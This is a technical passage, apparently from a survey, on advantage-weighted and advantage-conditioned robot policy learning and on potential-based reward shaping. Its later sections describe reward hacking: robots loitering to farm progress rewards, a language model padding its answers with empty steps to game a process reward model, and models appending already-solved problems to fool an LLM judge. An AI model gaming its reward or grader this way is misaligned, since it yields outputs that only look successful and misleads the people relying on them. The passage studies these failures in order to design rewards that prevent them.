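$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

with probabilities that add up to 1. The second sum is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives

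$$A(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}-\beta-\lambda=0$$

Everything except A and the logarithm is the same for all actions in the state, so the solution again has an exponential form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their advantages are −0.12, 0 and +0.30. With β = 0.2, the exponential factors are 0.55, 1 and 4.48. Multiplying the old probabilities by these factors and rescaling gives new probabilities of about 0.19, 0.20 and 0.61. The table compares these with the results for a larger and a smaller β.

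| β | New probabilities | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44, 0.30, 0.27 | +0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.61 | +0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.001, 0.004, 0.996 | +0.30 |

Recordings contain each action about as often as the old policy chose it, so the new policy can learn $\pi^*$ by imitating every recorded action with weight $e^{A/\beta}$. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method, abbreviated AWR. AWR's training objective leaves out Z(s), which changes how much each state counts but not which action probabilities are best in that state.

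A small β would be the obvious choice if the advantages were exact, but an estimate from a single recording can be wrong. The careless tug on the towel has a true advantage of −0.10, but each recording gives an estimate of either +0.10, because the cloth held, or −0.30, because it slipped. An action with zero advantage has a weight of 1.

| β | Weight from the tug's true advantage | Average weight from recordings |
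|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 3.70 |

At β = 0.05, the policy learns to imitate a harmful action almost four times as strongly as a neutral one. The exponential magnifies lucky outcomes, while an unlucky outcome can't push a weight below zero. More data doesn't solve this, because the bias is in the average weight. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias in their estimates, but found the method worked well anyway.

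They used β = 0.05 in every experiment and capped the weights at 20. In the three-action example, the cap lowers the best action's probability from 0.996 to 0.92. They found that the two most important parts of the method were subtracting the state's value and reusing data from earlier policies. Without the subtraction, every weight in a state is multiplied by $e^{V(s)/\beta}$, so training concentrates on states that already had high values. On a simulated four-legged robot, AWR reached a return of 5,067, compared with 181 for an older method that weights by total return. On a simulated humanoid, AWR reached 4,996, compared with 8,048 for SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that doesn't rely on imitation.

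The same β also has different effects on different tasks. Tang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *AWLS* that the weights are nearly equal when a task's advantages are small, but one sample can dominate a training batch when they are large. They rescale the advantages in each batch to run from 0 to 1, which limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights to about 20. A batch of 256 samples then has an effective sample size of at least 46.

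They used these weights to train a small network that adjusts the random input of a frozen policy. Across 12 simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 54.8% to 62.2%. A method that pushed the same starting policy towards actions with high learned Q-values reached 60.9%, only 1.3 points lower.

### Weighting, filtering or tagging

Another option is to imitate only the actions whose advantage meets a threshold, with equal weight on each recorded action. In the three-action example, keeping actions with an advantage of at least zero gives probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and an average advantage of 0.12. A threshold of 0.1 would leave only the third action.

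Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) prove in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* that multiplying the old policy's probabilities by any non-negative function that never decreases with advantage gives a policy at least as good as the old one. The exponential, a hard threshold and ARM's clamped weights all meet these conditions, so the guarantee applies to each of them if the advantages are exact.

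Advantage conditioning keeps all the data. During training, the policy receives a tag with each action that marks it as good or bad, and when it runs, it always receives the "good" tag. By Bayes' rule, the policy it learns under that tag is

$$\pi(a\mid s,\text{good})=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,P(\text{good}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{good}\mid s)}$$

If each action always gets the same tag, $P(\text{good}\mid s,a)$ is either 0 or 1, and the resulting policy is the same as with filtering. Any benefit over filtering has to come from what the network learns from the bad examples. This could be substantial, because a failed fold still contains information about how cloth moves and which movements to avoid. Like filtering, weighting loses some of that information, since actions with small weights barely affect training.

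Luck also affects tags differently. The tug gets a good tag in half the recordings, so its probability falls relative to that of an action that reliably gets one. But a tag doesn't record the size of a gain or loss. A movement that helps slightly nine times out of ten and ruins the fold the tenth time would be tagged good in 90% of recordings, even if it does more harm than good on average.

### Guidance at run time

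The policies in the guidance experiments generate actions by *flow matching*. They start from random numbers and change them in several small steps until they become an action, and at each step a network predicts the direction to move. In CFGRL, the method of Frans and colleagues, training hides the tag 10% of the time, so one network learns to act both with and without it. At run time, the policy combines the two predictions:

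$$v=v_{\text{no tag}}+w\,\big(v_{\text{good}}-v_{\text{no tag}}\big)$$

Setting w to 0 gives ordinary imitation, and setting it to 1 gives the policy conditioned on the good tag. A larger w exaggerates the difference between these two policies, which corresponds to raising $P(\text{good}\mid s,a)$ to the power w. Relative to an action that always gets a good tag, the tug's probability is multiplied by 1/2 at w = 1 and by 1/8 at w = 3. A small β in AWR has the opposite effect and raises the tug's relative probability.

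Engineers can also change w without retraining, whereas each new β in AWR requires another training run. They still need trials to find a good value, and performance falls if w is too high.

Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with AWR on 17 simulated tasks, using the same learned value function and the same kind of generative policy for both. CFGRL had the higher average on 14 tasks and tied on one. On a task of fitting a square nut over a peg, it succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 15.6% for AWR. Their theory doesn't fully explain the benefit of guidance, because each action's tag was fixed. The tag's probability given the action was therefore 0 or 1, and raising either number to a power doesn't change it. They tested the method only in simulation.

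### How RECAP works

Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence published RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies) in November 2025. RECAP applies advantage conditioning to real robots. Its policy, π*0.6, is a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion parameters.

RECAP computes advantages from the value model of steps remaining by comparing its estimates across 50 steps. The model outputs probabilities over 201 bins, and Amin and colleagues use the probability-weighted average of the bins as the value. A person only has to label each attempt as a success or failure.

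They then choose a threshold for each task so that about 30% of the demonstration data counts as positive during pre-training. When they train on a particular task, they set it so that about 40% of the robot's latest attempts count as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, they lowered that share to 10% because the starting policy already succeeded often but worked slowly.

The policy receives the result as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before it produces actions. Training omits the text 30% of the time, which makes guidance possible. Amin and colleagues mostly relied on a strict threshold instead, because strong guidance can cause overly aggressive movements. Where guidance helped, they used moderate weights of 1.5 to 2.5.

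Human corrections always get the positive tag, whatever the value model estimates. This assumes that the operator's corrections are good, which is plausible when the robot is about to drop a coffee cup. The value model still tags the robot's own actions in the same attempt.

After each round of collection, Amin and colleagues retrain the value model and policy on all the data for that task. They start from the original pre-trained checkpoints instead of the previous round's models because they found that this helps avoid drift. The table shows how much data they collected for the main tasks.

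| Task | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round, two rounds | None |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Box assembly | 600 per round, two rounds | 360 per round |
| Espresso | 414, one round | 429 |

### What RECAP achieved

The comparison policy had the same advantage-conditioned pre-training and had learned from demonstrations of the task, but not from the robot's own attempts. Adding those attempts and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For varied laundry, Amin and colleagues measured performance on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Final success rates were above 90% on all the main tasks except varied laundry.

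On T-shirts and shorts, success passed 90% after the first round, and throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second. The policies also worked for long periods outside formal trials, including 13 hours making espresso.

A separate experiment tested whether RECAP could remove one specific failure. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, the robot learned this without any interventions or new demonstrations, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. If training used those corrections, people may have shown the robot how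 to avoid the mistake. The T-shirts-and-shorts task is clearer evidence of learning without corrections, because the main text and the appendix agree that it had none.

Amin and colleagues also used the T-shirts-and-shorts data to train policies with AWR and PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The RECAP policy had by far the highest throughput. The AWR policy had a reasonable success rate but worked slowly. PPO training was stable only when each update was limited to a very small change in the policy, and the resulting policy performed poorly.

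This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of advantage conditioning. The AWR and PPO policies started from π0.6, which was pre-trained without advantage tags, while RECAP started from a model pre-trained with them. The strict 10% threshold also directly favoured fast movements. Amin and colleagues didn't include a policy that imitated only the positive actions, which would have shown whether training on the negative ones helped.

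RECAP's success also complicates the case against absolute scores. Its value model estimates how far the robot is from finishing, and it calculates advantages by subtracting one estimate from another, which Yu and colleagues criticize in χ0 for amplifying noise. The two estimates are only 50 commands, or one second, apart. If the longest T-shirt attempt lasts the full 200 seconds allowed, each of the value model's 201 bins also covers about a second. To distinguish a slightly fast second from a slightly slow one, the model has to detect a change of less than one bin.

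The tags make this easier because they only have to show whether an estimate is above or below a threshold. Setting the threshold as a percentile also removes any error that shifts all the estimates for a task equally. RECAP shows that subtraction can be good enough when the value model has learned from the robot's own successes and failures. It didn't test a model trained to predict changes directly, so we can't conclude that one would have done worse.

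### Does the policy use the tag?

In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest challenge to RECAP's way of conditioning. They argue that the signal weakens twice, first when a threshold turns noisy scores into tags, and again when the tags pass through the language part of the model before reaching the part that generates actions.

To avoid the first problem, they train a classifier to choose the tag directly from two frames. In training, a pair counts as positive if the second frame comes more than 30 frames after the first, so the labels still come from elapsed time. To avoid the second problem, they feed the tag into every layer of the action-generating network, where it changes the strength of the signals.

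The experiments covered two tasks, stacking three bowls and hanging a key. The dataset for each task combined 100 ordinary demonstrations with 100 that contained deliberate mistakes and retries. Each policy was run 30 times per task.

| Source of tags | How the policy receives them | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain behaviour cloning) | | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style threshold | Text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
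| χ0-style threshold | Text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Direct classifier | Text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Direct classifier | Every action layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The full method clearly improves on the RECAP-style version, with 27 successes to 15 on the bowls and 17 to 8 on the key. How much each change contributed is less certain. Moving the tag out of the text added six successes on the bowls and five on the key, but Wang and colleagues caution that the results don't establish separate benefits.

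The RECAP-style baseline also appears to have tagged a larger share of frames as positive than RECAP does. On held-out bowl recordings, 98.1% of its positive tags were correct, and it found 71.1% of the frames that should have been positive. The researchers counted every frame as positive except for about a second after each marked mistake, so these figures imply that the baseline tagged roughly 70% of frames. Amin and colleagues used 40% or 10% when training on a particular task. Training on a looser tag should change the policy's behaviour less. The baseline also had none of RECAP's advantage-conditioned pre-training and no further rounds of data from the robot.

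The text problem may also be specific to this setup. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained one policy on three tasks and named the task in the prompt. The policy succeeded 26.7% of the time at stacking bowls and never at the other two tasks. When it also received the task's identity through the action layers, success on the three tasks rose to between 50% and 80%. The policy apparently made little use of any text, whereas π*0.6 had learned from advantage tags across tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

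The experiments still suggest a check for anyone who trains with tags. Wang and colleagues keep the camera images and the random starting numbers fixed, switch only the tag, and measure whether the predicted movement changes consistently. The movement changed much less consistently with text tags than with tags in the action layers. A policy that produces nearly the same movement under both tags has learned little from the advantage estimates, even if those estimates are accurate.

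Other work from 2026 is more favourable to conditioning. With STEAM's scores, tags produced a better towel-folding policy than AWR did. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) builds on RECAP by giving the policy predictions of future states as well as values. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares its method with RECAP, but used an open-source reproduction because no official code was available. It tested only the learning step on a fixed amount of data, without RECAP's repeated rounds of robot experience. The paper doesn't present its results as evidence that either method is better.

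### When the estimates go stale

An advantage is relative to a policy, so improving the policy makes the old estimates outdated. In the three-action example, the update with β = 0.2 raises the value of the state by 0.16. If nothing changes later in the task, the advantages fall from −0.12, 0 and +0.30 to −0.28, −0.16 and +0.14, so the second action goes from average to worse than average.

Reusing the old estimates for another update would multiply the probabilities by $e^{A/\beta}$ again. This has the same effect as halving β, and it would raise the third action's probability from 0.61 to 0.90 without any new evidence. If the original estimate was too high by chance, the second update would greatly increase the error's effect on the policy.

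Changes in the policy's behavior later in the task also matter. The towel's slip hurt the steady policy much less than the shaky one, so the same recorded slip becomes less harmful as a policy gets better at recovering.

Each round therefore needs new attempts, so that the data include the states the current policy reaches. The value model then has to be trained on those attempts before the advantages, thresholds and tags are recalculated. RECAP refreshes all of these, but its value model also learns from the older data, so its estimate of average performance lags behind the latest policy. Choosing the threshold from each round's own attempts partly corrects for this. Discarding old data would reduce the lag but could make training less stable, since Peng and colleagues found that keeping more past data in AWR improved stability, though it could slow training down.

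Relative-progress labels stay correct for longer. Whether a fold has come undone doesn't depend on which policy is folding, so a label of −1 from the first round is still correct in the fifth. But the model trained on those labels can fail if the policy starts folding in a way that the labelled recordings don't show. Any threshold or average used to turn the model's scores into weights also needs updating.

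RECAP never updates the tags on human corrections. A correction that was much better than the first policy's actions would still be tagged positive even if a later policy were faster by itself. Amin and colleagues found a related limit on T-shirts and shorts. They used no corrections there because operators had trouble improving on a robot that was nearly as fast as they were.

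## Using advantage estimates as rewards during live training

A policy trained on recordings can imitate only the actions they contain, which limits the damage from a mistake in the advantage model. If the model overrates one failed grasp in a thousand, the policy copies that grasp too strongly. In live training, usually called online reinforcement learning, the policy makes new attempts, receives the model's score as a reward after each step, and changes to earn more reward. If the failed grasp mistakenly earns +0.5, a policy that happens to try it will learn to repeat it, and most of the policy's reward can end up coming from this error. Engineers call this *reward hacking*. Tan and colleagues point out that no training set covers every state a robot can reach, so a live policy will find some that are missing from the reward model's training data and that the model may score too high.

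A robot can learn to hack the reward by not finishing its task even when the progress estimates are perfectly accurate, depending on how the reward is calculated from those estimates.

### Paying for the level or for the change

Suppose an attempt ends when the towel is folded or after 100 steps. One robot raises progress by 0.2 per step and finishes in five steps. Another does the same for four steps, then keeps progress at 0.8 until the 100-step limit.

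| Reward at each step | Total for finishing | Total for waiting at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Current progress | 3.0 | 78.8 |
| Change in progress | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the reward at each step is the current progress, a bonus of 10 for finishing would raise the first robot's total only to 13. Rewarding the change in progress instead gives a robot nothing for waiting at 0.8, because its progress isn't changing.

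An agent rewarded for its current progress can earn more by not finishing, even if finishing doesn't end the attempt early. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) study agents that examine a series of images, store what they find and answer a question. They compare an agent that gathers all the evidence in the first step but never answers with one that works steadily and answers on the last step. If the task has 20 steps and ten equal subgoals, including the answer, rewarding current progress at each step gives the first agent a total of 18 and the second 10.5. Rewarding the change in progress gives them 0.9 and 1.

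They also trained a 3B model with each kind of reward. It fully completed 25.8% of 500 test tasks when the reward was the change in progress, 22.6% when it was the current level, and 23.8% with no progress reward. Rewarding the level was thus no better than giving no progress reward, while rewarding the change brought a modest gain of ten tasks.

*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, rewards changes in state for the same reason. Once the bulb is in its socket, it stays there, so a reward for having it there would keep accumulating until time ran out.

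Rewarding changes in the progress score also limits the harm from inaccurate scores. If every score is within 0.05 of the truth, the changes over a whole attempt add up to within 0.1 of the true total, because the errors in the intermediate scores cancel. If the scores themselves were used as rewards, their total over 100 steps could be off by 5. Individual steps can still get the wrong credit, as Chen, Qin and colleagues note, so a temporary error can mislead training even when the total is right.

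### The potential-based shaping theorem

*Shaping* adds rewards to a task to make it easier to learn, but it has sometimes produced unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which a learner on a bicycle earned a reward for riding towards a goal but received no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

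Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this. Let Φ be any function of the state, which they call a *potential*. At each step, add to the task's own reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Their theorem is that the best policies with the added reward are exactly the best policies without it, whatever the task.

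The reason is that the additions cancel. As Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, set out, the discounted sum over T steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the attempt never ends and γ is below 1, the term with $\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can affect. Without a discount, the sum is the final score minus the initial one. In the towel episode, the slip subtracts 0.3 and remaking the fold adds 0.3, so dropping the towel on purpose doesn't increase the sum.

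If an attempt ends, the potential of its final state must be zero. Suppose a towel is at 0.8 progress, and the robot can either stop or try a last fold that works 35% of the time and otherwise returns progress to zero. A folded towel earns a task reward of 1. The table shows the average total reward per attempt, starting from zero progress and without a discount.

| Reward | Stop at 0.8 | Try the last fold |
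|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0.35 |
| Task reward plus changes in progress | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| The same, with the final potential set to 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

In the middle row, the robot gets more reward by stopping than by trying. Setting the final potential to zero cancels all the progress rewards at the end and makes trying the better choice again. The progress rewards also can't safely replace the task reward, because on their own they would give 0.80 for stopping and 0.35 for trying.

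The theorem doesn't guarantee that the task reward is correct. Tan and colleagues give the robot a reward of 1 when the model's progress estimate reaches 0.95. If the model wrongly gives that score to an unfinished task, the shaping term will preserve the wrong goal.

Since the goal stays the same, the benefit has to come from faster learning. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, analyzes Q-learning, which stores an estimate of Q for every state and action. Adding the shaping reward produces the same updates as adding Φ(s) to each initial estimate. Shaping therefore speeds up learning when the potential is good, but it can slow learning down when the potential is poor.

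Results from robots fit this reasonably well. In simulation, Tan and colleagues reached 81.0% success with shaping and 79.9% with only a sparse reward, but shaping reduced the number of attempts needed to reach most of that success rate from 560 to 395. On eight real tasks, final success was 95.2% with shaping and 68.0% without. This gap is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best possible policy, because a robot with an hour of practice rarely reaches that policy. The sparse-reward policies on real robots also used a different training method, so shaping may not explain the whole gap.

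Such evidence is fairly new. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, an earlier study of a running humanoid, noted that reports of faster learning came mostly from grid worlds and other small problems. Most successful robot learning at the time used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee of potential-based rewards.

### Leaving out the discount

An engineer might pay the plain change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the training algorithm discounts later rewards. The plain change can be split into two parts:

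$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The bracketed part is harmless shaping. The rest adds a small fraction of absolute progress to the reward at every step, which again rewards loitering. With γ = 0.99, a robot at 0.8 progress effectively receives 0.008 per step, and the discounted total of these rewards over an endless attempt is 0.8.

Tan and colleagues call this a "semantic trap" and argue that it rewards stagnation. The effect is weaker than when the reward at each step is the full progress level, since a robot that waits at 0.8 gets no new reward and one that finishes gets 0.2. The robot still gains by finishing when success is certain, but waiting can be better when finishing is risky. Suppose the last fold works 35% of the time, changing progress by +0.2 if it succeeds and −0.8 if it fails. The average change is −0.45. Adding the average task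 reward of 0.35 gives −0.10, so the robot does better by waiting.

With the discount included and the final potential set to zero, waiting yields a reward of −0.008 per step, or −0.80 in total. Trying the fold yields −0.80 at once but earns 0.35 on average, for a total of −0.45. Trying therefore yields 0.35 more than waiting, the same difference as with the task reward alone.

When Tan and colleagues removed the policy-invariant shaping, average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. The robot learned to reach good enough states and stay there. In their derivation, the plain change lacks both the discount and the separate reward for completion. If the experiment used that version, the missing discount may account for only part of the drop.

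The correct formula can look wrong when checked step by step, because it can give a negative reward for progress. With γ = 0.99, moving from 0.800 to 0.805 gives a reward of about −0.003. Waiting at 0.800 would give −0.008, so advancing still gets the higher reward.

Leaving out the discount is common. In its offline reinforcement learning, for example, *Grana* adds each change in progress to the reward without discounting the later score, so the reward includes an extra amount for high progress. The policy learned from fixed recordings and couldn't practise loitering to collect it, which may be why the results were still good.

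### When the potential is the optimal value

The theorem allows any potential, but one choice makes the task almost trivial. Let Φ be the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the return that the best possible policy expects from state s. The shaped reward for a step is then

$$r+\gamma\,V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

Averaged over the states that the action might lead to, the first two terms are $Q^*(s,a)$ by definition. The average shaped reward is therefore

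$$Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=A^*(s,a)$$

which is the optimal advantage.

Suppose the best policy would succeed 90% of the time from the current state, and rewards aren't discounted. A firm grip keeps the chance of success at 90%, so its reward is 0. A careless tug lowers the chance to 75% on average, so its average reward is −0.15. A policy that picks the action with the highest average immediate reward, ignoring later rewards, is optimal because $V^*$ already accounts for what happens later.

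Klassen derives the same result from the other direction. Shaping lowers every optimal value by $\Phi(s)$, so with $\Phi=V^*$ the new optimal value is zero in every state. This is also why treating an exact optimal advantage as a reward, a mistake Knox and colleagues describe, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Nobody knows $V^*$ for a real task, since knowing it would mean the task was already solved, but a rough approximation can still help. Ng, Harada and Russell tested this on a grid where every move had a reward of −1 and went as intended about 80% of the time. As the potential, they used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. For a task with a towel, a learned progress score can serve as the potential. The closer the score is to $V^*$, the less the policy has to learn about the distant future. Errors in the score affect how fast the policy learns but don't change the goal.

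If the potential is instead the value of the *current* policy, the average shaped reward is the ordinary advantage under that policy. Choosing the action with the highest advantage at each step then improves on that policy, but usually doesn't produce the best one.

### When predicted changes don't add up

All of this assumes that the reward is the difference between two scores from the same function. A model that predicts changes directly takes two observations, a and b, and outputs a number f(a, b). There may be no single scoring function whose differences match all of these outputs.

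Suppose an advantage model gives +1 for a fast advance and 0 for a slow retreat, because neighbouring frames of a slow retreat look nearly the same. A robot folding a towel could then flick a fold into place, let it slide back slowly and repeat, earning +1 each time. A hundred loops would earn 100, while folding the towel properly might earn 5.

To rule this out, the predictions must satisfy a consistency condition for any three states:

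$$f(a,b)+f(b,c)=f(a,c)$$

If all three states are the same, the condition gives f(a, a) = 0, so staying in place gives zero reward. If c is the same as a, it gives f(a, b) = −f(b, a), so returning to a cancels the reward for moving to b. Applying the condition repeatedly shows that the rewards around any loop sum to zero.

The condition also implies that an absolute score exists. For any reference state o, let Φ(s) = f(o, s). Since f(o, a) + f(a, b) = f(o, b), we get f(a, b) = Φ(b) − Φ(a). Chen, Qin and colleagues prove a matching result for rewards computed from a progress score, which sum to zero around every loop only if they are differences of some function of that score. A direct model therefore gives zero total reward around every loop only if its predictions could have come from subtracting absolute scores. This is an argument for predicting absolute progress that doesn't depend on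 accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues extend this to discounted rewards. If an added reward gives the same total on every infinite path from a given state, it must have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). They also show that, when a policy can choose between the possible next states, no other added reward preserves the best policies in every task with those transitions, though one may do so in a particular task.

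A policy could exploit ARM's better-or-worse labels if they were used as rewards during live training. In the earlier example, a fold that takes ten seconds to make falls open in one second, so dropping it gives a reward of -1 and remaking it gives 10. The policy could gain 9 each time it dropped and remade the fold. Mao and colleagues used the labels only to weight recorded actions, where no policy could exploit them.

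The hops from Tan and colleagues have a similar problem if used directly as rewards. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 progress covers half the remaining work and scores +0.5, while going back loses a quarter of the completed work and scores −0.25, so the round trip earns +0.25 for no net progress. They avoid this by converting the hops to absolute progress before calculating the reward.

Training on reversed frame pairs, as TimeRewarder does, helps prevent a policy from collecting reward by looping between two states. But the model could still score every step of a three-state loop as a small advance. A constant error can also reward the wrong behavior. For example, a model that overestimates every change by 0.005 gives a total reward of 5 for standing still for 1,000 steps.

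One fix is to predict each state's progress relative to the starting observation, use that prediction as the potential Φ, and subtract the potentials of successive states as usual. This restores consistency but requires accurate predictions over long intervals.

Some hand-written rewards for robots are designed to reward advances without penalizing retreats. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses one for an arm that has to reach around pillars, so that detours aren't penalized twice. The arm also receives a penalty equal to its distance from the goal at every step, which reduces the net reward for moving back and forth. If it alternated between 5 and 6 centimetres from the goal, each round trip would incur a penalty of 0.11 (with distance in metres) and earn 0.01 times the weight on progress, so the net reward would be positive only with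 a weight above 11.

Another approach is to reward each advance only once. In *Adaptive Policy Switching of Two-Wheeled Differential Robots for Traversing over Diverse Terrains* (2026), a robot earns a reward only the first time it crosses each distance mark. The climbing task in *Fiatlux* similarly rewards only a new best height. This stops the loops, but a robot that climbs and then falls keeps all the reward it earned.

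### Padding, merging and appending steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the clearest early example from language models in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5B model on maths problems, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus a process reward model's score for each step. The scores estimated whether a step was correct, so an empty step such as "Understand pattern" could earn 0.98, and six such steps earned more than a correct answer. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji.

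Gao and colleagues tested two fixes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so only steps that score below the threshold change the total reward, by lowering it. *Delta* replaces each score with the difference between neighbouring scores. The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark when the model always chose the most likely token.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
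|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers + step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% |
| Correct answers + Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answers + Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers + Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The fixes removed the damage but did little better than the outcome reward alone. Across six models of 1.5B and 7B parameters, the combination beat the outcome reward on five, by less than a point each time. The gains were somewhat larger, up to 1.8 points, when the models sampled their answers.

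Delta resembles potential-based shaping but has the opposite sign. Each step's reward is its score minus the next step's score, except that the last step gets no process reward. The rewards from step k onwards add up to the score of step k plus the reward for a correct answer. Extra steps no longer increase the total, which solves the padding problem. But each step is still credited with its own score, so the method can favour steps that merely look correct. Under true shaping, the sum from step k onwards depends only on the score before that step and the score at the end. Process advantage verifiers are closer to this, because they reward the rise in the chance of success.

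Averaging the step scores instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem either. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained models with rewards from a language model that judges solutions in writing. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the models split simple operations into needless sub-steps. A solution with two correct steps out of three averages 0.67, but adding seven trivial correct steps raises the average to 0.90. When another formula divided the reward by the number of steps, the models put the whole solution into one step to score 1 out of 1.

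In the most damaging exploit in *ScalePRM*, the model appended a different problem that it had already solved. The judge scored the appended problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Rewarding differences in score could remove the incentive to split or merge steps, but it wouldn't help here because the judge scored the finished answer incorrectly. *ScalePRM* instead needed strict formatting rules, such as requiring a single answer with nothing after it.

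### Event2Reward in live training

*Event2Reward* combines the shaping formula with training on real setbacks. Its model predicts absolute progress from the instruction, an image of the starting state, a short history of frames and sometimes an image of the goal. It learns from elapsed-time labels on successful attempts without setbacks and from the comparisons around marked events.

Suppose a robot drops a cup and picks it up again. The model scores the moment before the drop at 0.60 and the recovered state at 0.55. For a frame during the drop with score p, the loss is

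$$\max\big(0,\;p-0.55+m\big)^2$$

where m is a margin. With m = 0.10, any score above 0.45 gets a penalty, and the model is free to choose any lower score. For stalls, the loss penalizes moving too far from the score at the start of the stall.

After adapting the model to the task, the researchers freeze it and add γp(next) − p(current) to the task reward, with p set to zero in terminal states. They tested this on four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, 40 tasks in total. All policies within a group had the same number of practice steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

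| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

On Spatial and Goal, neither competing model did better than the plain task reward, and Robometer was 10 points worse on Goal. Even with a guarantee about the best policy, a poor potential can slow the robot's learning so much that it never gets near that policy.

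Event2Reward may have outperformed Robo-Dopamine partly because it had more data, since it adapted to about 20 attempts per task and Robo-Dopamine to one demonstration. Robometer had the same attempts as Event2Reward. A more controlled experiment on four LIBERO-10 tasks started every version from the same checkpoint and measured average success during training. Elapsed-time labels alone gave 19.6%, adding preferences between whole attempts gave 19.4%, and adding the comparisons within attempts gave 36.7%. Keeping the extra data but turning off the comparison loss gave 19.1%, so the improvement came from the comparisons.

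The comparisons weren't enough by themselves. A version trained further on comparisons alone got the direction right in 58.9% of tests on unrecovered setbacks, compared with 54.5% for the combined model and 41.6% for elapsed time alone. But its scores varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt, so the shaping reward was almost zero. The elapsed-time labels gave the scores a useful scale. Even so, the combined model got nearly half of these setbacks wrong, and a live policy could exploit those errors.

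On real robots, the researchers gave each policy 30 minutes of training, including resets, and repeated each experiment three times. Success on three precise insertion tasks averaged 60.0% with Event2Reward, 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% with the task reward alone. On three easier manipulation tasks, the averages were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%. In a separate plug-insertion test, the robot reached ten successes in a row after 15 minutes with shaping and about 45 minutes without. That test was a single run of each, but it measures how much sooner the robot reaches the same goal, which is the benefit the theorem allows.

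## Testing the model before relying on it

The easiest tests to run on an advantage model need only the trained model and some recordings it wasn't trained on. They can quickly expose a faulty model, but they can't confirm that its scores are right. Testers first need to decide what the output should mean. For a motionless robot, a relative-progress score should be 0, while an advantage that includes a time penalty should be negative.

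### Tests that need no robot

The first test is to swap the two frames. If the model predicts that the towel gains 0.3 from frame A to frame B, it should predict a loss of 0.3 from B to A. Robo-Dopamine's hops scale gains and losses differently, so the sign should flip but the size can change. If an estimate includes a time penalty, the penalty has to be removed before comparing the two orders. Otherwise, the values of −60 and −52 in the laundry example give −2 in one order and −18 in the other.

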